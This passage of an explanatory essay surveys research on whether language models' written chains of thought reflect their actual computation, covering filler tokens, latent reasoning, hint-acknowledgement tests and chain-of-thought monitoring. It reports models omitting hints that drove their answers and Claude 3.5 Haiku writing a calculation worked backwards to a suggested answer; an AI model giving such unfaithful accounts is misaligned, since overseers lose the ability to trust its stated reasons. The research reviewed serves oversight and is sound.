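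The positive results show what a model could compute with the right weights. Merrill and Sabharwal assume idealised attention and a slightly modified way of rescaling activations, and they note that training may not find those weights. In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026), models were trained to track shuffled variables through Python sessions in which print statements revealed part of the state. The transformers learned to do this only when the print statements revealed the state often.

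### What the theorems leave open

These results concern whole problems, meaning every input of every length, so they don't show that explaining a single answer requires a list of steps. Suppose someone reshuffles five cups 500 times and then undoes the reshuffles in reverse order. The cups end up where they started, and a person can explain why without mentioning any arrangement in between. A fixed-depth network that has to handle every possible sequence of reshuffles may still need to go through a long series of states.

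The states also don't have to be readable. In Merrill and Sabharwal's proof, any tokens could name the states as long as the network used them consistently. A model could use 120 unrelated words to represent the 120 orders of five objects. Its written steps would look like nonsense to a reader but would be just as useful to the computation. If the steps are readable, there is still the question of whether they reflect the model's actual reasons.

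The network doesn't have to write out the states. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) covers transformers that apply the same layers repeatedly and use extra blank positions, called padding, as workspace. If the number of repetitions grows with the logarithm of the input length, these networks can solve every problem in NC¹, including the one with five objects. According to *Context-Free Recognition with Transformers* (2026), the same combination is enough to recognise any context-free language, including those with arbitrarily nested brackets.

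### Dots in place of words

Padding also shows that a written chain of thought gets its extra power from carrying results from the last layer back to the first, rather than from the additional positions. A transformer with a fixed number of layers stays within TC⁰ even if it is given a polynomial number of blank positions. These blanks, such as a row of dots, are known in advance, so they can't carry results back. *Looped Transformers* (2026) describes padding as adding workspace and repetition as adding sequential steps.

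Meaningless text such as dots, which researchers call filler, can still help a model answer a question. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, explains that the model can process the question in its activations at each dot, then use those activations through attention when it answers. This wouldn't work if the dots came before the question, because tokens can't attend to later ones.

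*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) showed that filler could match a chain of thought on certain tasks, but noted that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from it on common benchmarks. Newer models do benefit. In December 2025, *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reported that filler such as counting numbers raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on competition mathematics from 45 to 51 per cent when the model had to answer immediately. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) found gains in large models without any special training. The gains grew with the amount of filler, then levelled off and eventually reversed.

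Some of these effects may not come from extra computation. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested 17 kinds of filler on the model Qwen3-235B. Filler sometimes improved on an immediate answer but never did as well as a written chain of thought, and its effect depended on the task, the prompt and the kind of filler. In one multiplication test, Fibonacci numbers helped slightly, while animal or fruit names cut accuracy to nearly zero. Some fillers seem to act as cues about what kind of response is expected.

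When filler does provide extra computation, the intermediate states are in the activations and not in the text. But the theorem on padding implies that these states make the computation wider but not deeper, so filler should not be able to replace written steps on a long series of reshufflings.

### Reasoning in activations

Latent reasoning models are designed to take serial steps without words. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) describes two examples, Coconut and CODI. Coconut feeds the activations from the last layer back in as the next input, without choosing a word. CODI passes them through a small extra network first. Each result re-enters at the first layer, as a written token would, but it is a long list of numbers. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) notes that training doesn't directly supervise these lists, so they need not correspond to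 the steps a person would write.

Feeding information back in this way can help with the five-object problem. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026) trained such a model to reproduce the internal states of a recurrent one, using sequences of up to 16 reshufflings. The trained model reached 96 per cent accuracy on sequences of 32 and 65 per cent on sequences of 64. A standard transformer did considerably worse, even with eight times as much training.

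However, a model may have room for serial steps and not use it for them. *CALR* (2026) found that a latent reasoning model called RoT needed some activations fed back to it, but not ones specific to the problem it was solving. Removing the activations or replacing them with random values cut accuracy from 43 to 1 per cent. Accuracy was 42 per cent with activations from a different problem, and 43 per cent with one constant list for every problem. If the activations had held partial results, as the XOR machine's state does, importing them from another problem should have caused many wrong answers.

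*Reasoning or Just Prompting?* (2026) found much the same in LatentChem, a model that reasons about molecules. Replacing its latent states with others left its overall scores largely unchanged, but removing them changed how it organised its responses and often lowered the scores. The paper compares this to prompt tuning, in which engineers train a fixed list of numbers and put it before every question to steer a model towards a task.

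## Is a written chain of thought the reason for the answer?

A chain of thought is the text a language model writes before its final answer. It is the most obvious place to look for symbolic states within a run, because its tokens are discrete, people can read them, and the model takes each one as input before generating the next. Researchers can test this text the same way they test latent states, by changing it and checking whether the answer changes.

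Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, give the example of a model asked for the perimeter of a right-angled triangle whose shorter sides are 5 and 12 centimetres. The model typically writes that 25 + 144 = 169, that the square root of 169 is 13, and that 5 + 12 + 13 = 30. These written steps do not by themselves show that the model answered 30 because it had worked out the 13.

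That conclusion combines three claims: that the text affected the answer, that it did so through its ordinary meaning, and that it includes everything that mattered. A text might affect the answer for some reason other than its meaning, or it might affect the answer through its meaning but leave out another important cause.

Barez and colleagues also require soundness, meaning that the steps are correct by the relevant standards. They say soundness isn't strictly necessary, because a model may reason badly, but then include it in a list of jointly necessary conditions. It shouldn't be on the list, because if a model adds 25 and 144 wrongly and bases its answer on the wrong total, an accurate trace has to contain the mistake.

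### Changing the text

In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic published early tests in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They cut a model's reasoning short and made it answer, or inserted a mistake and let it continue. In the triangle example, a researcher could replace 13 with 14. If the model then answers 31, the written number affected its answer. If it still answers 30, it may have reached the answer another way.

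In these experiments, writing out the reasoning changed the final answer more than 60 per cent of the time on a set of algebra problems, but less than 10 per cent on three sets of elementary science questions. *Lie to Me* (2026) takes this difference to suggest that a model's faithfulness depends partly on the task.

An unchanged answer doesn't prove that the text did nothing in the original run. Barez and colleagues describe a model that still answers 12 for the square root of 144 after someone deletes the step "144 = 12 × 12". They point out that when one route to an answer is blocked, another can take over, as Suzy's rock would have done if Billy's had missed.

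A changed answer can also mislead. If the edited text is something the model would never write, the answer may change because the text is strange, not because the missing step was important. *Thought Anchors* (Paul Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) reduces this problem by having the model write a replacement for a particular sentence and then continue to an answer. Repeating this many times shows how much the answer depends on the original sentence.

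In one of their examples, a model is asked how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. Each hexadecimal digit corresponds to four binary digits, which suggests 20. But the first 6 is 0110 in binary and the leading 0 doesn't count, so the right answer is 19. The model was likely to answer 20 until it wrote that it could convert the number to decimal first, which made 19 much more likely. The decimal value is 419,430, which is between 2¹⁸ and 2¹⁹, so it needs 19 binary digits. In general, sentences that made a plan or reconsidered earlier work mattered more than those that carried out a calculation.

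Sentences near the end of a chain of thought may have little effect on the answer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports that in another team's experiments, corrupting a step no longer affected the answer after about 70 to 85 per cent of the text. The model had presumably computed its answer by then and was only writing it out.

### Effects without meaning

*Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) tested three models in an experiment about affordable housing. Asking for a rationale before the choice changed between a fifth and more than a third of the main choices, and the direction of the change depended on the model. This is good evidence that the extra text had an effect, but much weaker evidence that the arguments in the text changed the choices, since the instruction to give reasons may have done so by itself.

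Lanham and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the reasoning's meaning from other influences on the answer. They paraphrased the reasoning and found that accuracy stayed about the same, so the benefit didn't seem to depend on the exact wording. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler removed the benefit, so extra length alone wasn't enough. Both results support the view that the models used what the text meant.

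Kaya Stechly and colleagues got a very different result in *Beyond Semantics* (2025). They trained transformers from scratch to find paths through mazes. Each training example included a record of a search by A*, a standard algorithm that repeatedly explores the square with the lowest score. A square's score is the distance already travelled to reach it plus an estimate of the distance remaining to the goal. For example, a square four steps from the start and an estimated six from the goal scores 10.

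The researchers then trained other models on corrupted examples, which paired each maze and its correct path with the search record of a different maze. These models found paths about as well as the ones trained on correct records, and sometimes did better on unfamiliar kinds of maze. Even the models trained on correct records sometimes wrote an invalid search and then gave a correct path.

For a model trained on the corrupted records, "it chose this path because it had explored these squares" is false, even if the text looks like a search. The records still helped in some way, because models trained on paths alone did worse. However, these models had never learned a human language. An ordinary language model has seen a lot of text in which "the hypotenuse is 13" is followed by calculations that use 13, so it is more likely to use the sentence as a reader would. The maze experiments show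 that written steps can help a model that doesn't use their apparent meaning, but not how often this happens in ordinary language models.

### What the text leaves out

To test whether a chain of thought is complete, researchers need a case where they already know one cause of the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic created such cases by asking models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a statement that the answer is C. If adding the hint changes the answer to C, the hint is a cause, and a complete account should mention it. According to Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only about 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 per cent.

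Measurements from 2026 vary even more. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites a study by Young in which the faithfulness of 12 models with downloadable weights ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. A model's training method predicted its faithfulness better than its size did. The same paper cites evidence that rewarding models only for correct answers can lower faithfulness by 10 to 14 points without changing accuracy.

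James Chua and Owain Evans found that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for DeepSeek-V3, which had no special training in reasoning. The rate for one model also depends on the hint. *Lie to Me* reports another study in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. A single percentage for a model is therefore weak evidence of whether its written reasoning is complete in a new case.

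A chain of thought can leave out one cause of an answer and still be right about others. A hint might settle the choice between two answers that a model was already considering, and the model's written reasons might also have contributed. Barez and colleagues acknowledge Zaman and Srivastava's warning that tests with hints can overstate unfaithfulness, but reply that any notable amount of it is dangerous.

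A cause missing from the written reasoning can change how we should understand the whole text. Barez and colleagues describe a trigonometry problem that Lindsey and colleagues gave to Claude 3.5 Haiku with the hint that the answer was 4. Haiku wrote a calculation in which a cosine came out as 0.8, which led to 4. The attribution graph showed that it had worked backwards, choosing 0.8 because it would give the suggested answer. A reader could correctly see how the 0.8 leads to 4 but would be wrong about why it was there. A reason log in Chalmers's sense would need a link from the hint to the 0.8, which the written reasoning lacked.

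Many researchers rely on this kind of text anyway. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers about chains of thought. In 21.7 per cent of them, a central method or safety argument depended on the text reflecting the model's actual computation. The share was 40 per cent among medical papers, though there were only 35 of these.

### Text as stored state

Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) explain in *State over Tokens* how a text can be essential to an answer without being an account of how the model reached it. They ask readers to imagine solving a problem on a whiteboard while losing their memory every ten seconds. In each interval, they can read the board and add one word. People in this position would write down the results they needed next, perhaps in private abbreviations, and leave out much of the thinking behind them, so a visitor could easily misread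 the board.

A language model is in a similar position, because each new token depends only on the text so far and the fixed model:

Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ)

Here Sₖ is the text after k new tokens, M is the model, and ⊕ means adding the next token to the end. Engineers save some activations from one token to the next, but only to avoid recomputing them from the same text. For Levy and colleagues, the tokens are therefore the stored state of a computation. They must contain enough for the computation to continue but needn't describe what has already happened.

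This is right about where the information is, but a model can also use activations at earlier tokens, as it does with a row of dots. Although the text determines those activations, a reader can't see them by reading it.

Levy and colleagues illustrate their view with the Catalan numbers, which begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. Each number comes from all the earlier ones. For example, the number after 14 is

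1 × 14 + 1 × 5 + 2 × 2 + 5 × 1 + 14 × 1 = 42

A program writes down each number it calculates, and it needs the earlier ones (1, 1, 2, 5 and 14) to calculate 42. But Levy and colleagues think it would be odd to call this list an explanation of how the program got 42, because it leaves out all the multiplications and additions. Another program might calculate two numbers at a time and write down only the second.

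The list is more useful than they suggest. Someone who also knows the rule can use the list to explain the 42 and to work out that changing the 14 to 13 would have produced 40. But the list doesn't state the law. Like the XOR machine's trace, written steps can be accurate without showing which procedure connects them.

In a second version of the example, the program adds 10 to every number it writes and subtracts 10 before using it. It writes 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52 and works equally well, but a reader who takes the 24 literally is mistaken, because the program uses it as 14. Levy and colleagues argue that a model's "I need to reconsider this approach" might similarly have some function other than reconsidering.

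That is possible, but this reader would soon notice that if the numbers had their ordinary meaning, the rule would give 1,002 after 24, not 52. A hidden meaning is less plausible when a long argument makes sense at every step and changing a step has the expected effect. Levy and colleagues themselves suggest that training on human language may make models more likely to use words with their ordinary meanings, but they leave the question open.

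They also doubt that one text can easily be both an efficient store and a clear explanation. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) trained three models to reason more briefly. Their reasoning mostly became less useful for predicting their answers to related questions, but they continued to acknowledge biasing factors at a similar rate. When they did acknowledge these factors less often, the drop depended on how much shorter the text had become, not on its final length. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) trained models to keep more information about their output in their reasoning, which restored much of what earlier training had removed. So how well one text can serve both purposes depends partly on what developers reward.

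### When a model needs to write

People can often oversee a model by reading its chain of thought even if the text doesn't fully explain the answer. If a model can't solve a problem without writing, as with long series of reshufflings, the text must contain something the solution depends on, so a reader may learn a lot from it even if it is incomplete. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring the reasoning can reveal misbehaviour far more effectively than monitoring actions and outputs alone. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, says that such monitoring, like every other known method of oversight, is imperfect and will miss some misbehaviour.

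This view is compatible with most of *State over Tokens*, which also holds that the text contains what the next step needs. The two differ on how much of that information people can read. It is reasonable to expect necessary text to contain readable information, but necessity doesn't guarantee it, and *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) found exceptions in four models. The argument also covers fewer problems than it used to, because frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), a study from OpenAI, found that better pretraining and some design changes improve this ability.

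### Reasons of the kind people give

Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, argues that critics are wrong to expect a model's explanation to describe its internal mechanisms. When we ask people why they said something, we want reasons that, if true, would make sense of the answer, not a report on their nerve cells. People can't observe the mechanisms in their brains, and a language model can't observe its activations, but both can explain their answers in terms of content. On this view, a model's justification is correct if it fits the facts of the subject matter.

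*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from the comparison with people. In some experiments, people gave convincing reasons for a choice after researchers had secretly switched its outcome. If people's stated reasons can miss the real cause, a model's resemblance to people is no evidence that its reasons are accurate. Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, add that models could learn to produce plausible explanations just from patterns of reasoning in human text.

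Choi is right that an explanation can leave out the mechanism. But whether an explanation describes content or mechanism is a matter of vocabulary, which is separate from whether it claims to give a justification or a cause. "Clouseau thought the butler was lying because he knew the hotel was closed" doesn't mention nerve cells, yet it is false if Clouseau was relying only on what he knew about the train.

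Researchers can check some claims about content without looking inside the model. They can ask it for a small edit to its input that would change its decision, then make the edit and see whether the decision changes. If a model has classified a film review as negative, it might propose replacing "dull" with "gripping". *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models were better at proposing edits that worked. It also found that one way of prompting made the edits smaller and closer to what people would choose, but less likely to change the decision. A successful edit identifies something in the input that the decision depended on, but not the steps between the input and the decision.

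### Explanations that a checker can run

Another approach turns the explanation into a procedure and runs it. In *TRUE* (Yang, 2026), a model has to write its steps as instructions, without intermediate results or the final answer. For the triangle, the instructions might be to square 5 and 12, add the squares, take the square root, and add the result to 5 and 12. A separate checker receives only these instructions, not the original question. It uses a language model to interpret them and ordinary software to do the arithmetic and other operations. The explanation passes if the checker gets 30.

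Yang tested this with GPT-4o-mini on 200 questions from each of six benchmarks. The table shows how often the checker reproduced the model's correct answers, averaged over four ways of prompting the model:

| Type of question | Correct answers reproduced |
|---|---|
| School mathematics | 98.1% |
| Competition mathematics | 95.4% |
| Predicting what code does | 94.9% |
| Academic subjects | 85.8% |
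| Mixed reasoning puzzles | 68.2% |
| Questions that combine several facts | 38.5% |

The low score in the last row makes sense, because instructions such as "find the director's birthplace" don't supply the facts the checker needs.

This tests whether the steps are clear and sufficient, but not whether the model followed them. When someone asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the 1. A checker that ran those instructions would get 95 and approve the explanation, even though Haiku's attribution graph showed a different method. In Pylyshyn's terms, running the steps can establish only weak equivalence between the explanation and the model, not strong equivalence.

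Wrong answers make the gap easier to see. With ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, GPT-4o-mini got 14 of the 200 school mathematics problems wrong. For two of these, the checker ran the model's steps and got the right answer. Yang counts these as recoveries, which is reasonable if the aim is to solve problems. But steps that lead to the right answer can't fully explain why the model gave a wrong one.

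Yang also extends the method from one question to similar ones. The system changes details such as the numbers in a problem, then scores each step by whether it is correct and how often it can be executed on the new versions. A correct step that can be executed on eight of ten versions scores 0.8. A language model given a map of these steps was much better at predicting whether reasoning on related questions would succeed. This is a step towards a type-level explanation, but the map still describes successful procedures and may not match the model's internal computation.

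### Explaining an agent's run

A language model that works as an agent takes many actions before it finishes. For example, it might look up a booking, compare flights, change the reservation and send a confirmation. Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, describe such a run as a sequence:

s₀, a₀, o₀, s₁, a₁, o₁, …, s_T

Each s is the agent's state, each a is an action, and each o is what the agent observes as a result. A mistake early in the sequence can affect everything that follows, so explaining only the last action may leave out the action that decided the outcome.

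Common methods for explaining a single prediction, such as SHAP and LIME, score how much each input feature contributed. On an ordinary classification task, Chaduvula and colleagues found that these methods ranked the features consistently, with a correlation of 0.86. They then applied the methods to agents, using broad aspects of behaviour, such as choosing the right tool, as the features. The scores showed which aspects were associated with success across many runs, a type-level pattern, but couldn't reliably provide a token-level explanation of what had gone wrong in a particular failed run.

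The logs of individual runs were more useful. A language model read each log without knowing whether the run had succeeded and marked which of several rules the agent had broken. One rule was to keep a consistent record of the situation. If an agent finds two passengers on a booking but later changes the flight for only one, an investigator can search the log for the step where the second passenger disappeared.

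Inconsistent records were 2.7 times as common in failed runs as in successful ones. Chaduvula and colleagues also report that these inconsistencies reduced the probability of success by 49 per cent. This causal wording is probably too strong, because difficult tasks might cause both the inconsistencies and the failures. Researchers could test for a causal effect by correcting the record partway through a run and letting the agent continue.

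An agent's log has an advantage over a chain of thought because software outside the model records the actions and their results. If the agent writes that it will check the fare rules but the log contains no such check, the mismatch is easy to see. Chaduvula and colleagues recommend linking every stated intention to the action that followed and the evidence the agent had at the time. In the booking example, these links could show that the second passenger was still in the search results but missing from the agent's next instruction. An investigator would still have to examine the model's activations at that step to find out why it left that passenger out.
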